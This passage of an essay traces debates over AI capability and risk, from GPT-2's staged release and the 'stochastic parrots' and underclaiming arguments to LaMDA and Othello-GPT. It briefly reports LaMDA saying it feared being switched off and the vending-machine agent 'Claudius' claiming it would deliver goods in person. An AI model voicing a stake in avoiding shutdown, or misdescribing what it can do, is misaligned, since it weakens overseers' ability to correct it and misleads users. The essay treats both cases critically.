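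Ng argued that concern about superintelligence took resources from more serious problems. He wrote that fears of evil AI were already causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", and he told Stanford GSB in 2017 that such hype was covering up the much more serious problem of lost jobs. He thought AI's long-term dangers were small but expected it to affect workers greatly, so he was not asking people to care less about AI in general.

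But Ng didn't name any resources that anyone had misallocated. The two kinds of work also overlap. The panel recommended hiring more technical experts into government and funding research on how to assess AI's safety, privacy and fairness, which would have better prepared a government for either kind of danger. Like Ng, the panel gave no example to support its own claim, which was that public fear would impede safety research.

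*AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce these doubts among researchers. The comparison doesn't fit the sceptics of 2016 very well, because people who doubt a well-established finding have to explain away a lot of data, whereas Ng and Etzioni were disputing a forecast about machines that nobody had built.

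### GPT-2

The dispute had been about hypothetical machines until 14 February 2019, when OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release it. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company had trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Without further training, it could answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though not as well as specialised systems. This counted against the argument from labelled data and the Stanford panel's view that every application needed its own careful construction.

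Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI intern, describes how large a step GPT-2 was in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). In late 2016 he had searched through his own dialogue system's output for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. Now he was reading a whole GPT-2 story about unicorns that spoke English. But GPT-2 also sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. OpenAI had picked its published samples by hand, and admitted that only about half of the attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics.

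OpenAI published a technical paper on GPT-2 and a version of the model about 8 per cent of the full size. It held back the full model, the training data and the training code because it feared that people would use them to produce fake news, spam, abuse and impersonations in bulk. These concerns did not involve superintelligence. The company called this an "experiment" and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

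The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to release GPT-2, describes a flurry of press coverage about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release". Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai wrote *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) the day after the announcement. By then, the academic reaction was already largely negative, and critics were accusing OpenAI of seeking media hype. Another essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company. It answered critics who had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop by arguing that faking had never been so easy and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

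In May OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and watching what people did with them. The full model came out in November. By then the company and its university partners had learned several things about the risk:

- People found the text believable. In a Cornell study, 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real articles from The New York Times, though a person had first selected which of GPT-2's articles to show.
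- Extremists could adapt it. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained versions that wrote propaganda for white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism.
- Detection was hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text. If it also misjudged 5 per cent of human writing, then among 10,000 posts, 100 of them by a machine, it would catch 95 and falsely accuse 495.
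- OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing.

The last finding is weaker than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months, and OpenAI admitted that it could not know about every threat. But holding back the full model may not have protected anyone either. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Vanya Cohen, who helped rebuild the model, argued in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding it mainly slowed research on countermeasures, since such models were the best tools for detecting the fake text they generated.

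### Was it a false alarm?

GPT-2 could have made later warnings less credible, because OpenAI said the model was too risky to publish, then published it nine months later, and nothing terrible happened. Some researchers called the announcement a publicity stunt at the time, so OpenAI either lost credibility with them or already had none.

Other developers took OpenAI's caution more seriously. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute adopted staged releases for their own language models, and AI21 Labs published only a small version of its model. Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". In 2016 he had seen little reason to worry about superintelligence, but by 2019 his institute was holding back a program that could write fake news.

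These reactions all date from 2019, so they can't show whether GPT-2 led anyone to disbelieve a different warning years later. To find out, one would have to compare responses to a later warning between people who remembered the episode and people who didn't. Even that comparison could mislead, because people who already distrusted AI companies might be more likely to remember the episode.

Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, gave a defense of the decision that didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. He said that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that, if there were none, somebody had to create them. On this view, the decision was practice rather than a mistaken warning, though practice can still reduce people's trust if newspapers report it as a response to real danger.

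## Stochastic parrots and the charge of underclaiming, 2020–2022

In December 2019, a month after OpenAI released the whole of GPT-2, two linguists asked a smaller version of it how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University wanted to illustrate a claim about all such models. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that a system that learns only from text has no way to learn what the text means. (NLU is natural language understanding.)

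Bender and Koller were annoyed by their colleagues' vocabulary. The Google researchers who built BERT, an influential 2018 language model, had written about training "a model that understands sentence relationships", and marketing websites repeated such language. McDermott had complained about the same habit in 1976 but left open whether a program could understand, whereas Bender and Koller thought they could show that a language model like BERT never would.

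### The octopus on the cable

Their argument depends on a definition. By *form* they meant anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. By *communicative intent* they meant what a speaker is trying to get across, which usually concerns something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open. Meaning is then a set of pairs:

*M* ⊆ *E* × *I*

Bender and Koller defined meaning as the relation between expressions and the intents people can use them to convey, and understanding as working back from an expression to its intent. For example, someone who hears "Never ask two China trips to the same party" has to guess that a "China trip" is a person who has recently been to China. Text contains only the expressions, so Bender and Koller concluded that nobody could learn from text alone which intents they convey.

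They illustrated this with a story. Two people, A and B, live alone on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

The octopus can pass for B in small talk. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that in reply to similar messages. A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself, much as ELIZA's users did. When a bear then chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus doesn't know how to answer. Bender and Koller wrote that A, if she survived, would now realize she wasn't talking to B.

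The octopus story resembles Searle's Chinese room, but Searle assumed that the man in the room gave perfect answers. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They reasoned that people always have new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many messages and replies.

That reason is weak, because a learner can sometimes find a rule instead of memorising cases. Bender and Koller's own second thought experiment shows how. In it, someone trains a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and then asks it what a new program will output. Bender and Koller called the request unfair because code alone doesn't show what happens when it runs, which was their point. But colleagues had pointed out that the code on GitHub includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code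 should return for a given input. Bender and Koller conceded that a model might learn the meaning of Java from these tests if its developers had equipped it to recognise them. They conceded more than they seem to have noticed, because a model that learns to predict all the text on GitHub has to predict the expected results in the unit tests too, whether or not anybody tells it which lines those are.

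### Three plus five

Bender and Koller printed the first five answers GPT-2 gave to each question. For the question about the bear, one answer was to punch it with a stick and run to the store. Another gave the hashtag "#YouCanDoIt" and then became a news report about a grizzly. They also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals". Four of its answers were seven, six, ten and five, and the other went into a story without giving a number. They wrote that the sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

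OpenAI had already published results that contradicted this claim when the paper was presented in July 2020. GPT-3, announced that May, was over a hundred times the size of GPT-2 but still trained only to predict text. Given a few worked examples, it got all of 2,000 two-digit additions right and 80 per cent of three-digit ones, though only about a quarter of four-digit ones. It was not simply repeating memorised answers, since a search of its training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions, and its mistakes included failing to carry a one. A version less than a tenth the size got only about half of the two-digit additions right.

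GPT-3's response to the bear question is harder to judge. Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 Bender and Koller's questions. It got the arithmetic right and, after some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael thinks this misses the point, because Bender and Koller meant the bear to illustrate what the octopus lacked, not to test models. He adds that a person who has to coax a model towards a good answer is responsible for much of the result.

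This is a fair defence of the bear example but not of the arithmetic example, where they named a task and said that no pure language model would do it. They might reply that worked examples give the model more than form, since they had suggested something similar about prompts such as "tl;dr", which asks for a summary. But GPT-3 also got most two-digit additions right without examples.

GPT-2's failure had been weak evidence in the first place. As Michael points out, GPT-2 learned to continue web pages, and a web page containing the words "three plus five equals" may well be a joke or a story. A model can write a wrong answer because a wrong answer is likely to come next. The test therefore couldn't show whether GPT-2 was unable to add or had been prompted badly.

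Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, draws a broader lesson from the addition results. Many theories of the world would fit the messages on the cable, but the octopus could prefer the simplest, as astronomers did when they worked out the motions of planets they couldn't touch. The comparison is imperfect, because astronomers could at least see the planets. Still, Guerzhoy claims only that if there are barriers to learning about the world this way, nobody understands them well.

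None of this refutes the definition, because someone who insists that meaning requires a link to things outside language can still say that GPT-3 added correctly without understanding numbers. Bender and Koller had a similar answer ready for translation. They admitted that accurate translation by models trained only on separate collections of text in each language would seem to contradict them, but suggested that translation might not require understanding. A claim defended this way can't be used to predict what the next model will be able to do. It also doesn't cover today's chatbots, because developers now train them on pictures and human feedback too, and Bender and Koller had always allowed that such data might teach a model some meaning.

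### What the parrot paper was about

Bender's next paper on the subject was mostly about harm. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues asked whether language models were getting too big. Gebru, who shared first authorship with Bender, had co-led Google's ethical AI team.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" began with energy use. It cited an estimate that training one translation model, while software searched for the best design, released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. This was an extreme case; training BERT once took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. The paper also considered who would bear the environmental harm. People in the Maldives might lose their islands to rising seas, yet nobody was building large models in their language.

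The training text was the second problem. OpenAI had gathered the text for GPT-2 from pages linked on Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. Another collection excluded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex. This removed pornography, but probably also many pages where gay and transgender people talked about their own lives. Nobody could read these collections to check them. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to budget for documenting their data, and to collect only as much as they could document.

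"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" introduces the parrot in a section about readers. It argues that people can't help imagining a speaker behind fluent text, but a language model is only "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning. It warns that readers could absorb stereotypes from such text, or trust it when it was false, and that nobody would be accountable for it. One example is the Palestinian man arrested over a mistranslated "good morning". The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers got GPT-3 to write in the voice of a conspiracy theorist, and warns that extremists could use such text to make their message boards look busy.

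So the phrase "stochastic parrots" began as part of an appeal for more attention to safety, at least to present harms. Like Weizenbaum, Bender and colleagues had a low opinion of the machine's mind and saw its limits as a reason to be more careful.

### The dispute at Google

The paper became famous before most people could read it. On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced that Google had forced her out. Fortune reported that both sides said the company had asked her to withdraw the paper. They disagreed about what followed. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, and that Google had accepted her resignation. Gebru said she had asked to negotiate a leaving date, and Google cut off her email before she got back from holiday.

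Dean also wrote that the paper ignored too much relevant research, especially on making models more efficient and less biased, and that Google had only a day to review it. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft had 128 references and mentioned some such work, but argued that these efforts were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition protesting Gebru's dismissal, MIT Technology Review reported.

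The dispute was over the costs and harms of a technology that Google was already using in its search engine. None of Dean's reported objections concerned whether language models understand anything.

### From a warning to a verdict

Early coverage treated the paper as a warning. Bender's university announced it in March 2021 under the headline *Large computer language models carry environmental, social risks*. But "stochastic parrot" is much easier to remember than "documentation debt", the paper's term for data that have grown too large to document, and people soon used it without the rest of the argument. In December 2022, a few days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". He was responding to a claim about minds and did not address the paper's concerns about carbon emissions or training data drawn from Reddit. Politicians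 began using the phrase later.

Readers' verdict on capability had some basis in the paper, though. Bender and colleagues had written that "no actual language understanding is taking place" when language models do well on tests of understanding, and that the models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". The second claim is ambiguous. Everything a chatbot writes is linguistic form, including a correct proof, so the claim may rule out nothing. It could also mean that some tasks are out of reach, and readers decided for themselves which ones.

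*Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022), a blog post, contains a typical case. The economist Gary Smith had asked GPT-3 whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed. It told him there was nothing to worry about, then contradicted itself when he asked again. Smith wrote that algorithms find such questions difficult because they have no idea what the words mean. The contradictory answers were a very good reason not to trust GPT-3's advice about stairs. But his explanation also implied that the difficulty would last until algorithms knew what words meant, which three bad answers can't show.

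### Bowman's complaint

Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, thought that his own field was publishing claims that implied the best systems were significantly less capable than they were. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) called this "underclaiming". He acknowledged that hype was also a problem, and called a 2018 paper that claimed human-level machine translation a severe overstatement. But he thought that researchers trying to correct the hype often overcorrected.

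One way to underclaim was to cite an old model's failure as evidence against newer models. The SQuAD test asks a system questions about a paragraph. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed that adding a misleading sentence to the paragraph could fool the best systems, though not people. Bowman collected later scores on the same questions, which measure, out of 100, how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

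| Model | Year | Original paragraphs | Most damaging sentence added | Random misleading sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

In the hardest condition, the shortfall from a perfect score fell from 61 points to 31 in two years. Yet researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about neural networks in general. Bowman's main example was an award-winning 2020 paper in which Tal Linzen used that result to support a statement about "current deep learning systems".

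Linzen still had a point, because the weakness had shrunk but not disappeared. Adding the most damaging sentence lowered XLNet's score by 20 points, compared with 42 for ReasoNet. A reader who knew only the 2017 figures would have thought the weakness about twice as bad as it was.

Bowman also examined ten randomly chosen papers from a 2021 conference, all analysing how language models behave. None studied a model newer than summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis was nearly three years. The sample was small, and the gap was two years when he repeated the exercise on a later conference, but models could improve a lot in two years. On one test in a popular collection, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a 2020 model that researchers could use in almost the same way, scored 96 per cent.

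That test was a set of Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that people resolve by common sense. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for example, "it" must be the trophy. Researchers designed these puzzles to defeat statistical tricks. Michael recalls that at a 2015 panel, somebody asked Leora Morgenstern, one of the people behind the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), what she would conclude if a statistical system passed. She answered, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." Although this sounds like the AI effect announced in advance, she had some justification, because other researchers later found that accidental patterns made the puzzles easier than their designers had intended. DeBERTa's score of 96 per cent shows that it was far better than BERT at these puzzles, but it is weaker evidence of common sense.

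Tests built from a model's failures were another source of error. To make one, people write questions and keep only those that a particular model gets wrong. That model then scores close to zero by design, and similar models also do badly, however capable they are. These tests can help researchers find weaknesses, but they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Bowman accused Bender and colleagues of a related mistake involving a method that filters out the examples weaker models find easy. They had described this filtering as careful removal of misleading cues, and then cited the low scores as proof that no understanding was taking place.

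In August 2020 Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They were open about having made the tests difficult on purpose and having left out questions that a game based on GPT-3 had answered sensibly. Marcus had earlier published a list of GPT-2's blunders, and people who tried the same examples on GPT-3 found that it handled them well. Critics can always find new blunders, which are often worth knowing about, but counting them doesn't show whether the models are improving.

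### Did people misread Bender and Koller?

Bowman accepted Bender and Koller's core argument, given their definition of meaning, but thought other researchers were misusing it. One group cited it as evidence that particular models succeed by exploiting biased patterns, although it is a theoretical argument about what form can teach. Jang and Lukasiewicz cited it as proof that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, but then proposed a new technique for training a model on form alone, which could not have helped if the proof was sound.

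Bowman was too generous to Bender and Koller, however. He wrote that their argument alone makes no prediction about how models will behave on tasks that involve only language. This is true of the definition, but they had also predicted that a pure language model would fail a sensitive enough test and would be unable to add three and five. Some of the readers he criticised for finding a limit on capability in the paper had therefore read it correctly.

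### Two ways underclaiming could do harm

Bowman thought underclaiming would weaken warnings about present harms. For example, a company might use a language model to sort job applications. Researchers might tell its managers that the model doesn't understand language, when the managers can see that it saves them a lot of time. If the same researchers then warned that it discriminates against women, the managers would have less reason to listen, even though this warning was correct. A system can be both useful and harmful because the people it harms are often not the people using it.

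The other harm was poor preparation, because researchers who don't admit that language technology is improving will find it hard to persuade anyone to plan for its effects on jobs, surveillance or propaganda. Bowman extended this argument to catastrophic risks, which his field rarely discussed, and cited Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars as an example of the complacency he wanted to avoid. He called the arguments for catastrophe inconclusive, but said that language researchers would need to change their priorities if the arguments were right, and were well placed to explain why if they were wrong.

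Both harms are plausible, but Bowman gave no example of a company that had ignored a warning for this reason, or of a plan that had failed because of an underclaim. He also reported that one foundation alone had put more than $200 million into research on catastrophic AI risks, which underclaiming had evidently not prevented. He was concerned that language researchers and AI risk researchers hardly talked to each other, even though the risk researchers were increasingly studying language models.

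Much of what Bowman found also has a more ordinary explanation. Careful analysis takes time, and a researcher who wants to check an earlier result has to use the same old model. Some newer models were unavailable. OpenAI refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so they had to ask somebody else to run their tests. Several impressive scores had also turned out to rest on accidental patterns in the data, so it was reasonable to doubt the next one. Bowman granted most of this. A reader who takes a three-year-old failure for a current one will be misled whatever the writer's motives were, but the remedy depends on those motives. Telling researchers to be less negative won't help if they test old models because new ones are hard to get.

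His remedies were mostly practical. He wanted better software for repeating an analysis on new models, and a rule that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether much better ones existed, and whether the test was designed to trick it. Under this rule, Linzen could have kept his citation by adding a few words about the date. All of these models are now obsolete, and their scores are useful mainly for showing how quickly a true statement about AI could become false.

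### What language researchers believed in 2022

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence on whether the field was as divided between believers and debunkers as the quarrel might suggest. It reports a survey conducted in May and June 2022. Bowman was one of the organisers, and the first author, Julian Michael, had earlier written about the octopus. The 327 respondents had each recently published at least two papers in the field, and they made up about 5 per cent of those eligible. For most questions, they also guessed how many of their colleagues would agree.

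| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in the field this century | 17% | 47% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | not reported here |

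The percentages leave out people who declined to take a side. The sample leaned towards Americans and Twitter users, which probably raised the first figure, since 61 per cent of respondents in the United States agreed with that statement but only 31 per cent of those in Europe. Respondents were evenly split on understanding and estimated that split accurately. On scaling, they thought nearly half their colleagues agreed with the statement when only about a sixth did, the largest such error in the survey. The low agreement is not surprising, because the statement was extreme. But a researcher who believed that half the field expected scale to solve everything had a motive to push back hard, which fits Bowman's suspicion that people were overcorrecting.

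The answers on catastrophe suggest that doubting a machine's understanding doesn't necessarily mean dismissing its dangers. Women were less likely than men to agree that a text-only model could understand language (37 per cent against 58), yet 46 per cent of women considered an AI catastrophe plausible, compared with 36 per cent of all respondents. These are differences between groups, so they don't show that the same individuals held both views. The 36 per cent may also be too low as a measure of serious concern, because some respondents said they would have agreed if the question hadn't mentioned nuclear war.

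### The engineer and LaMDA

In June 2022, as the survey was ending, The Washington Post reported that Google engineer Blake Lemoine believed LaMDA, the company's unreleased conversational language model, was sentient, or able to feel. Lemoine had been testing whether it produced discriminatory or hateful language. He began discussing its rights with it, and its replies included statements that it was a person and feared being switched off. Google said its staff had reviewed his evidence and found that it did not support his claims. The company put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules and dismissed him in July.

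This was an inflationary claim with very little evidence to support it. Like any model trained on people's descriptions of their feelings, LaMDA would probably have produced such sentences whether or not it felt anything. Lemoine had also asked it a leading question. In the transcript he published, he told LaMDA he assumed that it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true.

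Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had co-written the parrot paper and whom Google had also dismissed, wrote in The Washington Post that they had warned the company people might believe AI was sentient. They had predicted that readers would find a mind behind fluent text, but how many would do so was a separate question. Google said that hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA and that it knew of nobody else who had reached Lemoine's conclusion, though the company had an obvious interest in making him look unusual.

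Lemoine was also familiar with the technology, so the claim that LaMDA was just predicting words would not have been new to him. He told the newspaper that he had concluded, as a priest and not as a scientist, that LaMDA was a person.

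## Whether "just predicting the next word" shows what a model cannot do, 2022–2026

Four months after Google dismissed Lemoine, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people could try a language model for themselves. "Spicy autocomplete" became a popular joke about it, and experts made similar remarks seriously. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) quotes the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge calling a language model "just a statistical algorithm" and Marcus saying such systems were "just looking, basically, at autocomplete".

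Two essays from early 2023 made the case at more length. Ted Chiang, a science fiction writer, began "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", in The New Yorker, with a faulty photocopier. In 2013 a German building company copied a house plan with three rooms of different sizes, and the copy gave all three the same area. To save memory, the copier had stored one label and reused it for the others because they looked alike. The copy was legible, so nobody could tell it was wrong just by looking at it. Chiang thought ChatGPT's made-up facts arose in much the same way. A model far smaller than its training text can't keep all of it, so it fills the gaps with something plausible.

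In "The False Promise of ChatGPT", published in The New York Times, Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull called ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching". They argued that anyone who lets go of an apple can predict that it will fall, but that intelligence lies in explaining why, which includes knowing what could not happen. They thought such programs could learn that the earth is flat just as well as they could learn that it is round.

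Chiang's comparison to a blurry copy leaves room for better models, because a copy can get sharper. But Chomsky and his co-authors described a limit that more data would not remove.

### What the training objective leaves open

The first and longest stage of training lowers the average penalty for the model's predictions. Written out in full, it is:

*L*(θ) = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; θ)

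The *x*'s are the tokens of the training text, *N* is how many there are, and θ stands for the model's weights.

The formula depends only on the model's probabilities, not on how the model arrived at them. A model that looked up every answer in an enormous table would get the same score as one that worked the answers out, if their probabilities matched.

A model that can add predicts unfamiliar sums better than one that has only stored answers. There are 900 three-digit numbers, so a table of all the sums of two of them needs 900 × 900 = 810,000 entries. Column addition needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying. Suppose a model has been trained on 8,100 of the three-digit sums, or 1 per cent, and is then given a new one. If it has only stored answers, it has none for this sum, and spreading the probability evenly over the 1,799 possible answers, from 200 to 1998,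 gives a penalty of about 7.5. If it can add, and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01.

So training rewards learning the rule for addition as long as new sums keep appearing, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will find the rule. If the same 8,100 sums kept repeating, a table of answers would work just as well.

Chiang made nearly the same point. He wrote that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would probably be to derive the principles of arithmetic and write a calculator program. Because GPT-3 got only about 10 per cent of five-digit sums right, he concluded that it hadn't done this. That was a reasonable inference from GPT-3's results, but he could not have settled the question just by knowing that the model predicts the next word.

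### From a description to a limit

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) coined the term "redescription fallacy" for concluding that a system lacks an ability merely because its workings can be described in low-level terms. By the same reasoning, a piano could never produce harmony, since it is only a set of hammers striking strings. The argument needs a further premise, supported by evidence, that hammers and strings cannot produce harmony, or that next-token prediction cannot produce the ability in question.

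It is also hard to say where such descriptions should stop. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) asks why a strict critic would talk about predicting words when the computer is only doing arithmetic. A critic who answers that "prediction" is a useful description of the arithmetic has accepted that higher-level descriptions can be useful, and "reasoning" might be another useful one.

Millière and Buckner still take the sceptics seriously. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now called Blockhead, that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic list. Most philosophers agree that it would not be intelligent. Neural networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, where there is no rule to learn. Millière and Buckner therefore propose starting from the assumption that a language model is a Blockhead and seeing whether the evidence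 refutes it.

Researchers can test that assumption because it is specific. In one test, SCAN, they train a network to turn commands such as "jump twice" into actions, then give it combinations that were not in its training examples. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations. Later ones, some with adjusted designs or extra training examples, got good to perfect scores. The hypothesis that a network had only memorised its examples was useful, but it was false for those later networks.

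Another version of the argument is that a simple goal can produce only a simple system. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that people would then be "just next-child producers", since evolution selected their ancestors for leaving descendants. They call such arguments "justaism", a name they take from Aaronson. The comparison shows that a simple goal can lead to a complicated mind, but not that it must, since evolution also selected bacteria for leaving descendants and they cannot do algebra. Hussain and colleagues grant that evolution took place in a richer environment than text from the internet.

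The second kind of justaism Hussain and colleagues discuss is "it's just a machine". If "thinking" means something only humans do, machines can't think, but neither can chimpanzees. They admit that this position is logically valid, but object that once researchers stopped defining words this way, they learned a lot about animals.

### Arguments from failure and arguments from origins

Grzankowski and colleagues examine two more careful strategies. One, the *robustness strategy*, is to reason from failures. A student who really understands arithmetic should do well on any teacher's test, so if he does well only on one teacher's, he may have seen the questions. Language models have failed in this way on an old riddle, in which a boy's father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says, "I can't operate, that boy is my son." The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave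 this answer even to versions in which the mother had died.

Grzankowski and colleagues reply that people make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people say two, forgetting that the Ark was Noah's, and nobody concludes that they can't reason. The comparison is fair up to a point, but if a defender can attribute every failure to a quirk, no failure will ever count against the model. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would count. A hospital choosing a model needs to know how often the model will fail on the hospital's own cases, whichever side is right about the reason.

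The *etiological strategy* is to argue that because a model learned to predict text, there is no need to suppose that it believes or understands anything. For this to work, explaining the model's behavior by prediction must rule out explaining it by belief or understanding, and must also be the better explanation. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt that it is better, because "it predicts the next token" fits whatever the model does, whether it passes or fails a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs.

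The training objective can suggest where a model will go wrong. In *Embers of Autoregression*, R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded messages in a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, and 13 per cent of the time when it was an improbable one. This is probably the best use anyone has made of the autocomplete idea, because it gave a specific, testable prediction about a weakness, which was useful to anyone relying on GPT-4 for unusual material.

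Shevlin, who co-wrote the paper with Grzankowski, has since tried to identify which mental words might apply to language models. His 2026 article borrows a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who thought that a full account of any information-processing system must describe its purpose, its procedure and its physical parts. The human sense of temperature, for example, has a purpose (noticing when it is too hot or cold), a procedure (comparing signals from warm and cold sensors) and physical parts (nerves). An account at one level doesn't make the others redundant, so describing a language model as matrix multiplication doesn't settle whether a psychological description also applies.

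But some mental words depend on the lower levels more than others do. Some people report having no mental images, yet can still work out how an object would look if rotated. We say that they solve the problem without mental imagery, not that they have a different kind of it. Shevlin calls concepts that depend more on the lower levels "deep". Nausea is deep because it involves particular bodily processes, so a chatbot is a poor candidate for having it. Belief is "shallower" because we attribute it mostly from what someone does.

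Shevlin then compares three views. On the first, language models are mindless machines, and mental terms are never appropriate for them. On the second, they are role-players, and we can talk about a chatbot's wishes as we talk about Hamlet's. This view works well for cases like "Claudius", a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine, which announced that it would deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. Its weakness is that Hamlet is played by an actor with real intentions, and it is unclear what fills the actor's role in a chatbot. Shevlin therefore leans towards a third view, on which models are minimal agents that have, to a degree, something like beliefs and desires.

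None of this shows that language models understand anything, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Hussain and colleagues say they offer no positive case for machine cognition, and Shevlin sets aside consciousness and whether a model's internal states are really about anything, which is what many sceptics care about most. Hussain and colleagues also exempt Bender and Koller's octopus argument from the charge of justaism, because Bender and Koller explain what the machine lacks and why. In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Cappelen and Dever hold that systems like ChatGPT have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions in the full sense. They reject what they call the "Just an X" fallacy, but they need further arguments to reach that conclusion.

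### Looking inside the models

Researchers can examine a model itself if a description of its training can't settle what it has learned. In *Large Language Models*, van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) point out that networks trained only to predict words come to represent how phrases nest inside one another, without being taught grammar. They add that this doesn't require the models to "really" understand their input.

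The best-known experiment used Othello, a board game in which a player captures the opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. Whether a move is legal depends on the whole board. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained to predict the next move from lists of moves, without being shown the board or told the rules. It almost never predicted an illegal move, even when the researchers excluded all games with one particular opening move from its training data and then tested it on those games, so it can't simply have memorised them.

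The researchers then trained a small second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity, and it usually could. Because a probe may find information that the model never uses, they also altered this activity in the middle of a game, as if a disc had changed colour. The model's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that Othello-GPT records each square of the board as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player moving. Looking for these labels made the model's record of the board even easier to read, and simple vector addition was enough to change it. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and found similar representations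 of the board in all of them.

This is strong evidence against Marcus's claim that language models "do not have those models of the world", and the parrot paper had said much the same. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), researchers have largely settled on defining a world model as an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state behind the data. Othello-GPT has a world model by that definition. But Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, and every move in the training data was legal. A model of human affairs built from web pages would be much harder to learn and to check. *MetaOthello* reports that the wider dispute continues.

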